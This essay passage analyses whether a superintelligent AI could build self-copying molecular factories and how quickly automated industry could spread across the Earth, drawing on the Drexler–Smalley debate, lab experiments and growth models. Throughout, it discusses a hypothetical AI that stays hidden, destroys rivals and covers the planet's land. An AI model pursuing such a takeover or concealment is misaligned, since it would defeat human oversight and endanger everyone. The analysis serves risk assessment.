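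Drexler replied that his factories would contain no enzymes or living cells. Conveyors and positioning devices would bring the molecules together in a dry environment and prevent most unwanted reactions by keeping the wrong molecules apart. If a step gave the wrong product, the designer would choose a different position, molecule or target.

In his last letter Smalley accepted that pushing two molecules together produces a reaction, but said it is usually the wrong one. He had seen no convincing argument that more than "a very, very short list" of reactions would work reliably this way. He thought that for anything more complicated, the arm would need something like an enzyme at its tip, and the enzyme would need a liquid.

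Drexler has the stronger argument about fingers. His proposal doesn't require separate control of every atom, and in 2003 a Japanese group used a microscope tip to pick single silicon atoms out of a surface and put them back, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that atoms always stick to the wrong thing. Smalley also overstated the need for water. KurzweilAI's *Drexler vs. Smalley on molecular assembly* (2003) includes Drexler's later reply that many enzymes work without it, as experiments since 1984 had shown.

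The short list is a much better objection, and the letters don't settle it. Drexler can point to the great variety of substances chemists already make in solution or from vapour, including metals, semiconductors and diamond. That shows the bonds can form, but not that a mechanical arm can form them one at a time, a million times a second, with almost no mistakes.

A short list of reactions could be enough if it contained the right ones. Drexler says in the Open Philanthropy interview that computer chips use about a third of all non-radioactive elements, mostly because current manufacturing methods require them. He thinks chips could be made with far fewer, for example by using carbon nanotubes or copper as conductors, silicon or diamond as semiconductors, and some insulator. However, for the factory to copy itself without outside supplies, the list must also cover every essential part of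 the factory, including the tools and whatever reloads them.

### Metals, insulation and motors

Other sceptics have gone through the parts of a tiny self-copying machine and asked how each would work at that scale. Metals are one difficulty. A sheet of aluminium in air has a thin skin of oxide over pure metal. If a machine added aluminium atoms one by one in air or water, each new layer could oxidise, and the machine would end up with a lump of oxide. Corrosion is also worse for small parts, because a larger share of their material is at the surface.

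Motors are another difficulty. Most electric motors use coils and magnetic cores, which work badly when they are very small. Electrostatic motors, which use the attraction between electric charges, work better at that size, and engineers already make microscopic ones on silicon. But they need conductors, switches and insulation, and electrons can leak through an insulating layer only a few atoms thick.

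Drexler considered these problems in *Nanosystems*, which has sections on conducting paths, insulating layers, electrostatic motors, seals, pumps and vacuum systems. His machinery would work in a sealed space without air or water, so the metal would have nothing to react with. Sceptics reply that any machine which constantly takes in molecules from outside will also let in gas, and that pumping it out takes energy. This seems a strong objection to a free-floating replicator the size of a bacterium, but a weaker one to a desk-sized factory, which has far more volume per square centimetre of wall.

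Loose parts in a dry box would probably stick together, because small objects attract each other strongly for their size and there would be no water to keep them apart, as there is in a cell. Parts mounted on an axle or a conveyor can't drift into each other, but they still have to slide past one another without seizing up.

Sceptics also point out that enzymes work by changing shape. An enzyme flexes to grip its target and to use the energy of one reaction to drive another. A rigid arm can't do that, and it has no obvious way to detect whether a reaction has happened. Drexler would use motors to supply the energy, and *Nanosystems* describes devices that check the shape and position of a part by touching it. No one knows how well such a check would work at a million operations per second.

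Molecular factories wouldn't have to make everything themselves to contribute to habitat destruction. An AI could use them to make computers, robots and solar cells, and smelt its copper in an ordinary furnace. The objection about metals would then apply only to how fast the AI could build. If every power station needs a thousand tonnes of conventional copper, construction can go no faster than mines and smelters can supply it, however quickly the molecular factories multiply.

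### What the reviewers concluded

The most thorough official review is the National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006), which examined the US government's nanotechnology programme. The government had asked a narrower question, whether molecules that assemble themselves could be useful in manufacturing, and the committee answered yes for materials and simple devices. It also explained that self-assembly alone won't produce complicated machines, because simple self-assembly can't correct errors. The chance of a fatal error therefore increases with the number of parts, until almost every machine has one.

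The committee then chose to consider the broader question of factories that build complex products with molecular precision. It said that to make large objects, these factories would have to combine a very low error rate with very high speed and nearly perfect energy efficiency. It found no specific flaw in Drexler's calculations, according to Open Philanthropy, but it didn't trust them as a forecast. It concluded that the speeds, error rates and efficiencies such systems might eventually reach "cannot be reliably predicted at this time", and recommended experiments.

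Britain's Royal Society was more dismissive, reporting no evidence in the peer-reviewed literature that such machines were possible. But it gave the subject only two pages, which Open Philanthropy thinks are mostly about the roaming assemblers of *Engines of Creation* and less about factories.

Open Philanthropy carried out what it calls a shallow investigation, based mainly on conversations with five people. They generally found it plausible that some form of molecular manufacturing is possible in principle. Two of the five were Drexler and Phoenix, so the sample isn't very independent. Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham, thought it would work only with a limited range of materials. Nobody told the investigators that the letters between Drexler and Smalley had settled the matter, and the investigators knew of no generally accepted proof or refutation. They also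 admitted that they didn't fully understand what many of Drexler's 1992 estimates meant.

This evidence neither rules out molecular manufacturing nor strongly supports it, and people who treat Smalley's letters as a refutation go too far. A calculation can go unrefuted for thirty years because it is right, or because few people have the time and mix of skills to check it. Some form of molecular manufacturing is probably possible. The claim that a factory could make nearly everything, including itself, in an hour is much stronger, and so far its only support is theoretical.

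### What laboratories have built

The most direct evidence comes from scanning probe microscopes, which move a very sharp tip across a surface. A scanning tunnelling microscope measures the electric current that flows between the tip and the surface, and an atomic force microscope measures the force between them. Both can also push atoms around or pick them up.

*A Technical Review Of Nanosystems* (Rintamaki, 2024) surveys the experimental record. In a 1990 paper, Don Eigler of IBM reported spelling out the company's name with 35 xenon atoms on a nickel surface, at four degrees above absolute zero. The demonstration became famous, but it was an easy case because the atoms were only weakly attached and would have drifted out of place if the surface had warmed up.

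Stronger bonds are harder to work with. In 2000, Saw-Wai Hla and colleagues used a tunnelling microscope to carry out every step of a simple organic reaction on individual molecules. Groups in the United States and Australia learned to cover silicon with a single layer of hydrogen and remove chosen hydrogen atoms with current from the microscope's tip. In 2004, the Australian project used this technique to place single phosphorus atoms at selected sites in a silicon crystal. The National Research Council took these results as a sign that no fundamental barrier prevents patterning at the atomic scale. But it called the experiments slow and very difficult, and saw "a vast gulf" between them and industrial production.

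The 2003 experiment with silicon atoms is closer to what Drexler had in mind, because the researchers used mechanical force alone. They worked at 78 degrees above absolute zero, in a very high vacuum. Rintamaki considers it one of the most important papers in the field. In 2014, another group showed that a tip could move atoms up and down without changing, as it must if it is to repeat a job. In 2016, researchers built a rewritable memory that stores a kilobyte, or about 8,000 bits, in the arrangement of single atoms on a surface. That required placing many atoms correctly, but they all lie in one flat layer.

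Building with carbon was the most important experiment for Drexler's factories, but for a long time nobody published it. A 2008 theoretical study proposed a minimal set of tools for making diamond by mechanosynthesis. Rintamaki found no published experiment that had directly followed it up by 2024.

*Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (2026) is about building carbon structures on hydrogen-covered silicon. *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (2026) describes how an inverted-mode scanning tunnelling microscope works. This type of microscope usually holds a sharp tip over a flat sample. The researchers instead attached molecular tools to a flat wafer, where the molecules stand upright and act as tips, and built on the flat end of the probe above them. The building area is more than five nanometres on a side. Some tool molecules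 land badly on the wafer, but the researchers can recognise the good ones because each produces a sharp image of the probe.

The paper's title refers to donation and abstraction, which mean adding atoms to the workpiece and removing them. Both are basic operations in Drexler's scheme, and the tool is a single molecule with a reactive end, much as he proposed. The paper is evidence against the view that mechanosynthesis is a fantasy, but it is weaker evidence on whether Smalley's list of reliable reactions is long enough to build a factory.

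These experiments are still far from producing a replicator. A microscope that placed one atom every second, without stopping or making a mistake, would need 46 days to build one of Drexler's four-million-atom arms. An arm of the same kind could do it in four seconds. A smaller arm might be enough. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis* mentions a later attempt to design a similar device atom by atom, which came to only 2,596 atoms. The microscope could place that many in about 43 minutes, but they would have to form a stiff, working three-dimensional arm with moving parts.

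Part of the gap in speed between present experiments and Drexler's million operations per second comes from the size of the equipment. The tip of a microscope may be one atom wide, but the equipment that moves it is large enough to see, and large things can't move back and forth as quickly as small ones. An arm a hundred nanometres long wouldn't have this limit, so the slowness of present experiments is weak evidence against Drexler's figure, although nobody can test it until somebody builds the arm.

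Rintamaki, who broadly believes in the project and was planning experiments to support it, lists five milestones: mechanosynthesis of any kind, a three-dimensional structure, a motor, an assembler, and an object large enough to see. By Rintamaki's account, researchers had clearly reached the first by 2024 and were taking steps towards the second. No one had built a motor by mechanosynthesis. Chemists have made molecular motors by ordinary synthesis, but these perform far worse than those in Drexler's designs.

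Drexler would rather start with biology. In the Open Philanthropy interview, he describes a device made of biological molecules that assembles itself in water and works a little like a 3D printer. It would build objects by exposing chosen spots on a surface where passing molecules could attach. These devices would build stiffer, more precise ones, and later generations would rely less and less on water until the last worked without it.

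Some of the technologies such factories would need already exist. Researchers can design DNA strands that fold themselves into chosen three-dimensional shapes, a technique called DNA origami. By 2006, researchers had modified a natural rotary motor protein so that adding zinc stopped it and removing the zinc restarted it, according to the National Research Council. Researchers can also use software to design proteins that have no natural counterpart. David Baker's group did this in 2003, and Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for computational protein design.

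Designed proteins and DNA origami don't copy themselves, though. Ribosomes make the proteins, and other equipment makes the DNA strands. Specialists also disagree about the later steps. Of the people who spoke to Open Philanthropy, the physicist Richard Jones preferred to start with soft biological materials, as Drexler does, but doubted that they could ever lead to hard, dry factories. Moriarty was more enthusiastic about building directly with microscopes.

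## How soon could a superintelligence get them working?

Even if molecular factories are possible, someone has to get from today's microscopes that place atoms one at a time to a factory that can build another factory. An AI that could do this in a month might finish before anyone noticed. If it took twenty years, the AI would have to stay hidden or in charge throughout, using only ordinary tools.

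Yudkowsky and Soares expect it to be quick. On the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they say the engineering seems "mostly like a cognitive challenge", and they don't expect the testing to take very long. They also believe existing hardware could probably let a superintelligence think at least 10,000 times as fast as people do. At that speed, an AI could do 27 years of thinking in a day, and would have almost two centuries to consider the possible results of a week-long experiment while it waited. They present the short timetable as a guess, and say their book's argument doesn't depend on it.

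### How much time can thinking save?

Faster thinking speeds up only the thinking part of the work. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this, and in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, also on the website, they imagine a three-hour shopping trip that includes two hours on horseback. A car ten times as fast as the horse cuts the travelling to 12 minutes, but the shopping still takes an hour, so the trip is only two and a half times as fast.

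Amdahl's law, from computer science, gives a way to estimate how long an AI would need for a project. If the project would take people T years, a share p of that time is thinking, and the AI thinks k times as fast, it needs T × (1 − p + p/k) years. Some sceptics have guessed that molecular factories are at least 60 years away at the recent rate of research, if they are possible at all. If 90% of those 60 years were thinking, an AI with k = 10,000 would need six years. If 99% were thinking, it would need about seven months, and at 99.9% it would need 24 days. Thinking a million times as fast would barely change the first two figures. The dispute is therefore mostly about how much experimental work remains and whether the AI can speed that up too.

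Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence could cut the time it spends on experiments. It might realise that old data already contain the answer, or find a quicker test that is nearly as reliable. It could run many experiments at once, or one complicated experiment whose results no human could interpret. It could engineer a bacterium that takes instructions by radio, so that it no longer had to wait for lab technicians. If it had ten plausible theories, it might build a device that works under any of them instead of testing which one is right.

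Some of this is convincing, but the examples are weaker than the general point. The Human Genome Project's scientists kept finding and removing bottlenecks, which saved two of its planned fifteen years. Engineers get space probes right with very little testing in space, but they build them from materials and components that other people have tested on the ground for decades. Einstein's general relativity is a better example, because it explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had already measured. But nobody has measured most of the reactions an AI would need to build with single molecules. Papers from laboratories with different equipment and contaminants may fit many accounts of what happens at a surface, and a superintelligence could list all of those accounts without knowing which was true.

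### The cost of simulating atoms

An AI could skip many experiments if it could simulate them accurately. Physicists have known the relevant equation, Schrödinger's, for a century, but it is hard to solve. Every electron affects every other, so a full solution has to cover every combination of positions the electrons might occupy.

One sodium atom and one chlorine atom, the smallest unit of table salt, have 28 electrons between them. On a coarse grid with ten points in each direction, each electron has 1,000 possible positions, so the 28 electrons together have 1,000^28, or 10^84, possible arrangements. A computer would need to store a number for each arrangement, and there are more arrangements than atoms in the observable universe. Each additional electron multiplies the total by 1,000, so a computer with a thousand times the memory could handle only one more electron.

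Physicists get round this with approximations. The most popular, density functional theory, tracks the overall density of electrons rather than every combination. In its simplest form, the computing time rises roughly with the cube of the number of electrons. If a small supercomputer takes a minute to simulate 100 electrons, it takes about 17 hours for 1,000 and about two years for 10,000. A more accurate method, GW, scales with the fourth power. If it takes 100 minutes for 100 electrons, it takes two years for 1,000 and 19,000 years for 10,000.

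The smallest robot arm sketched atom by atom has 2,596 atoms, and would have about 10,000 outer electrons if it were mostly carbon. Simulating Drexler's four-million-atom arm would take the same machine nearly eight billion years, even with the method that needs less computation. Thinking faster doesn't shorten these simulations. To an AI that thinks 10,000 times as fast as a person, a 17-hour simulation feels like 19 years, and the AI's thinking takes up computers that could be running the simulation.

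Nobody would simulate a whole arm this way, though, because bonds break and form only at the tip. A chemist can apply quantum mechanics to a few dozen atoms there and treat the rest as balls joined by springs, which takes far less computation. Drexler says ordinary ball-and-spring software can easily model the machinery. Researchers can also train a neural network on many small quantum simulations and use it to predict the results of larger ones, although its predictions will reproduce any errors in the small ones.

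Those errors matter most at the tip. Freitas, Merkle and two colleagues simulated a tool that holds a pair of carbon atoms and is meant to leave them on a diamond surface. Attaching the pair to the surface released about 3 electronvolts, roughly the energy of one bond between carbon atoms, so that step was easy. But when the tool pulled back, taking the pair with it required less energy than leaving it behind. The germanium version left the pair in place in only one of five simulated attempts, and the silicon version never did. In a later, more elaborate simulation, the germanium tool succeeded every time. A tool that fails four times in five is useless, so somebody has to find out which simulation is right.

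### Ten months on diamond

That takes laboratory work, and surfaces can be hard to work with in ways that calculations don't predict. Moriarty, the Nottingham physicist, began a project in 2008 to test mechanosynthesis on diamond. After ten months, his group had a few blurred images of the surface and had not moved any atoms.

The trouble was mostly with the microscope's tip. On silicon, researchers can often repair a spoiled tip by pushing it gently into the sample, which leaves fresh silicon atoms at the end. Diamond is too hard for that, so the group repeatedly had to move the tip to a piece of metal, restore it there and bring it back. Good diamond surfaces also took a lot of preparation, whereas heating silicon to about 1,200°C and letting it cool produces large flat areas. The group gave up on diamond and switched to silicon, where it used a tip to operate a tiny mechanical switch.

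A superintelligence might have foreseen some of this, since the hardness of diamond is well known. It would still have to deal with contaminated samples, leaking vacuum chambers and other problems specific to one laboratory that textbooks don't cover. It couldn't work out which impurities are in a particular lump of silicon from the laws of physics alone.

On the other hand, the diamond project suggests that better ideas can save a lot of time. The researchers who built carbon structures in 2026 used silicon and an inverted microscope, and nothing obvious in physics prevented someone from trying that in 2008. A much better designer might have thought of it in an afternoon, but would still have had to make the tool molecules and find out which ones worked.

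### Choosing parts that are easy to predict

Drexler's supporters have a good reply to the argument about how much computation simulations need. A scientist studying a given material has to take it as it is, but an engineer who finds one reaction hard to calculate can use another. For example, *Nanosystems* describes computers made of sliding diamond rods. Drexler chose them because in 1992 they were easier to analyse than electronic ones, though nobody thought they would be the best possible computers.

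Choosing reactions with a wide margin of safety also makes up for inaccurate simulations. In a simple model, an unwanted reaction at room temperature becomes ten times rarer for every 0.06 electronvolts of extra energy it needs. To keep errors to one in a trillion, the engineer needs a gap of about 0.7 electronvolts between the right reaction and the wrong one. If the calculated gap is 0.7 but is off by 0.3, the real error rate could be worse than one in ten million, which would ruin the factory. An engineer who only accepts reactions with a calculated gap of more than 1 electronvolt is safe despite the same mistake. Simulation can then rule out thousands of doubtful candidates with little effort and leave a few to test.

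This answers the claim that an AI would need perfect simulations, but the AI might still need experiments. Diamond attracts theorists because it is one of the most regular materials, which makes its behavior easy to calculate. It is still very hard to work with, and Moriarty's microscope experiments on it failed.

If an AI examines a billion tool designs with a slightly faulty simulator, many of the designs that look best will look good only because of the fault. Thinking longer with the same simulator can make this worse. Wider margins help only if the AI has some idea how large the faults are, which it learns by comparing simulations with real results.

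The steps needed to build the factory are also harder to predict than how the factory would work. Stiff machinery in a vacuum may be fairly easy to model, but if the AI starts with proteins, as Drexler recommends, its first machines will be floppy molecules that jostle about in water.

Protein design, at least, has improved enormously. In *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies*, Drexler (2024) says that he proposed the protein route in 1981 and that results were disappointing for the next 40 years. He says AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, and newer systems that generate designs have removed the obstacle. He agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares that design will be the bottleneck and that AI will set the pace. But he says the chain of developments "remains long", because several more generations of materials and devices must follow protein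 machines.

Each generation has to work before it can build the next, so extra laboratories don't shorten the chain much. If there were five generations and each took three months to build and debug, the AI would need 15 months, even with a million laboratories and no time spent thinking. In that case, an AI with a lead of less than 15 months would not finish the fifth generation before a rival caught up. The website says that a lead of only months could be enough for an AI that has this technology to destroy its competitors.

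### Ordinary robots first

The AI might go through intermediate stages between hiring a few technicians and building molecular factories. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a podcast from the research organisation Forethought, Davidson and MacAskill discuss an industrial expansion in three phases. In the first, AI systems direct human workers. In the second, robots and factories can build more of themselves without people. Atomically precise manufacturing arrives only in the third.

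This order would remove many of the practical objections. An economy full of capable robots could make microscopes by the million, prepare samples day and night, and replace a broken pump without waiting for a delivery. It could also try thousands of approaches at once, including many bad ones. A robot economy would be very hard for the AI to hide, though. It would also already be able to build power plants and computing centres, so molecular factories would speed up construction but would no longer be necessary for it.

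Drexler says advances in robotics, production and automated research lead in the same direction as nanotechnology and have broadly similar implications. He also says AI matters more than any particular physical technology.

Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that AI could drive a century of technological progress in a few years. If a century of progress took five years, the sceptics' 60 years of progress would take three. But that rate is an average over all technologies, and a technology that depends on slow laboratory work could easily lag behind.

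Hardly anyone has tried to do better than such averages. *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, quotes the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, who expects inventions such as molecular nanotechnology within a year or two of there being a vast population of superhuman AIs. Epoch AI finds it quite plausible that AI would improve very fast once it automated AI research, but complains that people rarely work out how difficult the inventions themselves are. It proposes defining a technology exactly, assuming a certain number of AIs with certain abilities and equipment, and then estimating the time needed. If a billion AIs as good as the best human experts could build molecular factories in a few years, a billion smarter ones surely could too.

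### What AI does in laboratories now

AI systems already plan and interpret real chemistry experiments, which gives some early evidence about how far intelligence can reduce the number of experiments needed. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (Aspuru-Guzik, 2026) describes an AI agent that operated a chemical analyser during a search for the best oxidant to make an organic dye. Within limits set by people, the agent submitted measurements, interpreted the results and flagged failed experiments. Organic chemists confirmed its interpretations.

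The more interesting test replayed stored data and let the agent choose what to measure next. It reached the best condition at about its seventh measurement, roughly half the average of 14.5 for a random order. A perfect guesser would have needed one measurement, so no amount of intelligence could have saved more than about 93% of the measurements a random order takes in this search. Intelligence can save more in larger searches, and building a molecular factory would involve some extremely large ones.

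A bigger project involved Google and Molecule.one. In *Нове відкриття в хімії, засноване на штучному інтелекті*, an article on a Ukrainian news site, Сизов (2026) reports that a team of AI systems spent a month working with an automated laboratory. The systems helped to pick a promising area of chemistry, planned and ran the experiments, and analysed the results. They saved people much of the work, but the project would have failed without people. Molecule.one's chief executive, Piotr Byrski, says that laboratories are built around humans, and that trying to automate one exposes many small steps that nobody had noticed.

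Maintenance is one of the jobs people still do. Sisson (2026), in *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed*, describes laboratories that work around the clock on everything from batteries to cancer therapies, while students still deal with the breakdowns. A system of AI agents also now runs complex materials simulations from start to finish, according to Argonne National Laboratory's *Scientists deploy AI agents to accelerate discovery of new materials* (2026). This saves experts' time but doesn't by itself make the simulations' physics more accurate.

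It's harder to judge whether AI can manage a long research project with no clear test of success. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly but see a "growing chasm" between its performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. Some of their evidence comes from Kirgis, Kapoor, Schwartz and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*. The researchers gave agents the central questions of two unpublished AI papers, along with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to answer them. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay about the study, says that the agents dropped their most ambitious aims within a day, based on poor data, and that both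 used less than half of their credits for AI models.

The study covered only two papers, the reviewers knew that an AI had written them, and the subject was AI research, not chemistry. A superintelligence would by definition not give up on a good idea after one day, so the study is weak evidence of how it would behave. The distinction between the two kinds of task is more useful. A computer can check a proof in seconds, and an AI can learn from millions of such checks. A computer can just as easily check whether a molecular tool works in a simulation. Testing the tool in a vacuum chamber takes hours or weeks, so the AI gets far fewer chances to learn.

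Kapoor and colleagues also argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change than on AI's abilities. Much of this wouldn't apply to an AI acting on its own, because it wouldn't wait for a regulator or a grant committee. It would still have to wait for physical processes, such as a sample cooling.

### What would change the estimate

A few years seems a better guess than a few weeks for an AI that starts from today's laboratories. The guess depends on how many generations of tools Drexler's chain needs and how long each takes to debug, and nobody knows either. An AI that started after human researchers had completed most of the chain would need much less time.

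Blind predictions would be the most informative evidence. If researchers published simulated success rates for fifty new molecular tools before anyone made them, and the laboratory results then matched, that would be a strong reason to shorten the estimate, because it would mean an AI could do most of the selection by thinking. If a third of the tools failed for reasons nobody had simulated, the estimate should be longer.

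It would also matter if a microscope built a working three-dimensional part, such as a bearing, from a computer's design on the first attempt, or if a protein machine assembled something stiffer than protein, which is the next step in Drexler's sequence. If getting that machine to work took years of adjustments that didn't carry over to its successor, the later steps would probably be slow too.

Automated laboratories will provide evidence sooner. Their operators could report how many experiments each new AI model needs to solve the same kind of problem, and how long the equipment runs before a person has to fix it. If the number of experiments keeps falling as models improve, Yudkowsky and Soares are probably right that thinking can replace much of the testing. If the number levels off while models keep improving, thinking probably can't replace the remaining experiments.

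## How fast could factories spread across the Earth?

Once the first self-copying factory works, the time it needs to cover the planet depends on how much land it starts with and how quickly the covered area doubles. Like the number of replicators in Drexler's bottle, the area grows exponentially, from A₀ at the start to A₀ × 2^(t/T) after time t, where T is the doubling time. Setting this equal to the total area A and solving for t gives:

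t = T × log₂(A/A₀)

The logarithm is the number of doublings, so the covering time is the number of doublings multiplied by the doubling time.

The Earth has about 149 million square kilometres of land, or 14.9 billion hectares. A factory complex that starts on one hectare has to double 33.8 times to fill it. To finish in 30 days, it would have to double every 21 hours. Covering the oceans too would take fewer than two more doublings. The size of the first factory also matters little, since starting on a single square metre would take only about 40% more time at the same doubling rate.

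The AI might also start with far more than a hectare, if it had already taken over a large industry. Humanity uses about 18 terawatts (TW, or trillion watts) of power on average. A good thin solar panel at a sunny site delivers about 40 watts per square metre, averaged over day and night, so matching humanity's use would take about 450,000 square kilometres of panels, roughly the area of Sweden. Panels covering all of Earth's land would deliver about 6,000 TW. Growing from 18 TW to 6,000 TW takes 8.4 doublings, so doing it in 30 days would require doubling every 3.6 days.

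| Doubling time | From one hectare to all land (33.8 doublings) | From 18 TW of solar power to 6,000 TW (8.4 doublings) |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 34 years | 8.4 years |
| One month | 2.8 years | 8.4 months |
| Ten days | 11 months | 12 weeks |
| One day | 34 days | 8.4 days |
| One hour | 34 hours | 8.4 hours |

To cover the land in Bostrom's "days or weeks", factories would therefore have to double in about a day or less from a small start, or in a few days from a very large one. Most of the land would be covered near the end. Ten doublings before it is full, the factories would occupy only about a thousandth of it, an area the size of Bangladesh.

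The table assumes that factories use everything they make to build more factories, and that heat, distance and scarce elements never slow them down. It also assumes a constant doubling time, which is unlikely if the technology improves.

### Ordinary factories without workers

The longest estimates of the doubling time are for factories much like today's, with AI and robots in place of the workers. Such factories could start an industrial explosion, in which physical growth accelerates once automated factories can build more of themselves without human labour. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a rough research note by Davidson and Hadshar, estimates the initial doubling time in two ways.

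The first estimate compares factories' output with their value. In 2022, the physical capital of American manufacturing was worth about twice the sector's annual output. If all that output were more capital of the same kind, the stock would double in about two years. Davidson and Hadshar think very capable AI managers could make the same equipment two to four times as productive, which would cut the doubling time to a year or less.

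Their second method estimates how soon a humanoid robot could pay for itself. A robot that costs $100,000 and works day and night might do $240,000 worth of work a year, so it would pay for itself in five months. But a growing population of robots would also have to build the factories that make robots, and rushing that construction is expensive. This raises the estimate to one or two years. Saving the wages of human engineers and managers might then halve it. The authors trust this method less than the first, and they give the initial doubling time as "a few years" in an appendix, so their headline figure of about a year is rough.

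Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, used much more detailed data and got a similar answer. The US government publishes input-output tables, which record what each of about 400 industries buys from every other, and companion tables, which list the equipment and buildings each industry holds. Together they show roughly how much steel, electricity and machinery it takes to make more steel, electricity and machinery.

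Industries that depend on each other can't grow at different speeds for long. If steel mills doubled every six months while the workshops that build their machines doubled every two years, the mills would soon run out of machines. To sustain its fastest possible growth, an economy therefore needs a particular mix of industries, all growing at the same rate. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to calculate that rate, and Binder applied his method to the tables for 2017, replacing the workers with robots and computer chips.

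The result is a doubling time of about a year, which hardly changes if robots and chips cost ten times as much, because they make up a small share of what the economy has to build. Binder still finds a doubling time well under two years when construction delays are included. This assumes 2017 methods and no new technology beyond the AI and robots.

Some constraints would slow such an economy only if people ran it. If half of its output went to consumers, it would double every 20 months, but an AI with no people to supply could reinvest everything. Binder also finds that replacing fossil fuels with solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants, at today's costs, would push the doubling time towards two years, but an AI that didn't care about the climate could burn coal instead.

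Economists who study the near future expect much slower growth. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) are very optimistic about what AI will be able to do, but they call growth above 10% a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and suggest a baseline of 4% or 5%. The two results are compatible because Moll and Imas forecast the GDP of human economies, while Binder calculates how much physical output machines could produce if someone used them only to make more machines. Vasco Grilo, who reposted *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), Moorhouse's interview with Binder, comments that Binder's analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible but give very little information about how likely it is. The possible rate is the relevant one for habitat destruction, since the scenario already assumes an AI that wants to build as much as it can.

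### Getting faster

Factories could be copied faster if they were not designed around human workers and wages. *The AI industrial explosion part 3 going faster*, from the same series by Binder, looks for quicker ways to use existing or historical technology. Automated companies don't need offices, canteens or driver's cabs. They can also build cheap equipment that wears out quickly, because in an economy that doubles every year, a 30-year machine is a negligible part of the total for nearly all of its working life. Some older methods also become attractive again when robots do the work, because machinery is then what takes time to reproduce. A steel mill from 1947, for example, used more workers but less machinery for each ton of steel. Together these changes give a doubling time of four to eight months.

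Delays limit further improvements. If a new machine starts working only after a lag L, an industry with doubling time T grows by a factor of 2^(L/T) in the meantime, so the machine must be that many times as productive to keep the growth going. If L is a month and T is a year, this factor is only 1.06. But refining copper with electricity takes about a week, and an industry that doubled every day would grow 128-fold in that time. A one-day doubling time therefore allows few slow steps, even in making minor parts.

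Growth would also accelerate as robots became cheaper to make. Forethought collected estimates of how many times production in other industries must double before costs halve, and expects one to five doublings for robots. When robots cost half as much to make, the same factories can make twice as many, so the doubling time halves too.

Suppose the first doubling takes a year and the doubling time then falls smoothly, halving after every three doublings. The doublings take 1 year, 0.79 years, 0.63 years, 0.5 years and so on, which adds up to less than five years however many there are. If the doubling time halves only after every five doublings, the total is still under eight years. The first few doublings take most of that time, so an AI that started with ordinary robots could spend years getting fast enough to cover the planet in weeks.

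One of Forethought's calculations shows why the series can't continue forever. People have built fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots so far, and 5% of the sunlight reaching the Earth could run about 100 trillion. If costs keep falling through that billionfold increase, the doubling time drops to a few days on the cautious assumption, a few hours on the middle one, and less than a second on the optimistic one. No factory could double in a second, so the cost trend must break down before then. Where it breaks down depends on the machines' physical limits.

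### Energy payback as a speed limit

The energy payback time of a power source is the time it takes to produce as much energy as was used to build it. If a solar panel takes 100 megajoules (MJ) to make and produces 10 MJ a day, its payback time is ten days. An industry that runs only on such panels can't grow faster than they can supply the energy to make new ones.

With an energy payback time P, the fastest possible growth rate is 1/P. New panels supply energy for making more panels as soon as they are in place, so the growth compounds. The shortest possible doubling time is P × ln 2, or about 0.69P, which is about seven days for the panel in the example. Doubling takes longer if some of the energy goes to anything other than making panels.

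By this standard, today's electricity supply is slow to reproduce. In Binder's model of an American economy that runs on solar power, iron and steel plants could in about 19 days make up for what it takes to build them. Machine-tool factories could do so in 29 days, but solar power stations would need 1.6 years.

A commenter on *The industrial explosion*, the LessWrong version of Forethought's note, argues that no hard physical limit prevents the payback time of solar panels from falling from a year to a day or two, citing duckweed, a floating plant that can double very quickly. Binder has sketched a solar power system designed to copy itself as fast as possible, assuming plenty of robots and decades of engineering progress but no molecular manufacturing.

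Binder's solar panel only has to last a year, so it omits most of the material in an ordinary panel, which is there to survive 25 years of weather. It is a plastic film, slightly thinner than a sheet of paper, which machines unroll over the ground and fix with steel staples. The film contains two layers of perovskite, a family of crystals that absorb light so strongly that each layer can be half a micrometre thick. The top layer captures visible light and the bottom one infrared. The film weighs about 100 grams per square metre, roughly a hundredth as much as a glass panel.

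Making a square metre of panel takes about 4.1 MJ, half of it for the plastic. At 40 watts, the panel generates that much energy in about 28 hours, so the commenter's guess of a day or two is reasonable for the panel alone.

### Power lines, batteries and smelters

A factory also needs wires and power at night. Adding local cables and a device to raise the voltage increases the payback time to 1.7 days. Carrying the power 1,000 kilometres increases the payback time to about 12 days, mostly because of the aluminium in the lines and the steel in the towers. Engineers can use thinner lines at higher voltages, but the towers must then be taller to keep the current from jumping to the ground, so raising the voltage further soon stops saving material.

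Batteries store energy in chemical bonds, and making their materials involves breaking and forming bonds of similar strength. A battery therefore tends to take more energy to make than it can hold. Binder partly avoids this by using iron ore, which takes almost no energy to obtain, as the main ingredient. The battery stores energy by turning the ore into iron and releases it by letting the iron rust. Making the battery still takes 3.8 MJ for every megajoule it delivers in a cycle, and it loses about 45% of the energy that goes in.

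Batteries lengthen the payback time over short distances but shorten it slightly over 1,000 kilometres, because they let the power line carry energy steadily day and night. A line connected directly to the panels carries nothing at night and must be thick enough for the midday peak, so it needs about 2.5 times as much metal to carry the same energy.

The factories that make all this also take energy to build. An aluminium smelting cell designed to last a year takes about 2.6 million MJ to build, and making aluminium in it for that year takes 62 million MJ. Building the cell therefore adds only about 4% to the total if it runs for the full year. But in a fast-growing industry, most machines are new. If the industry grows at a rate r, the average age of its machines is 1/r. At 10% a day, that's ten days, but a smelting cell has to run for 16 days before making its aluminium has used as much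 energy as building the cell did.

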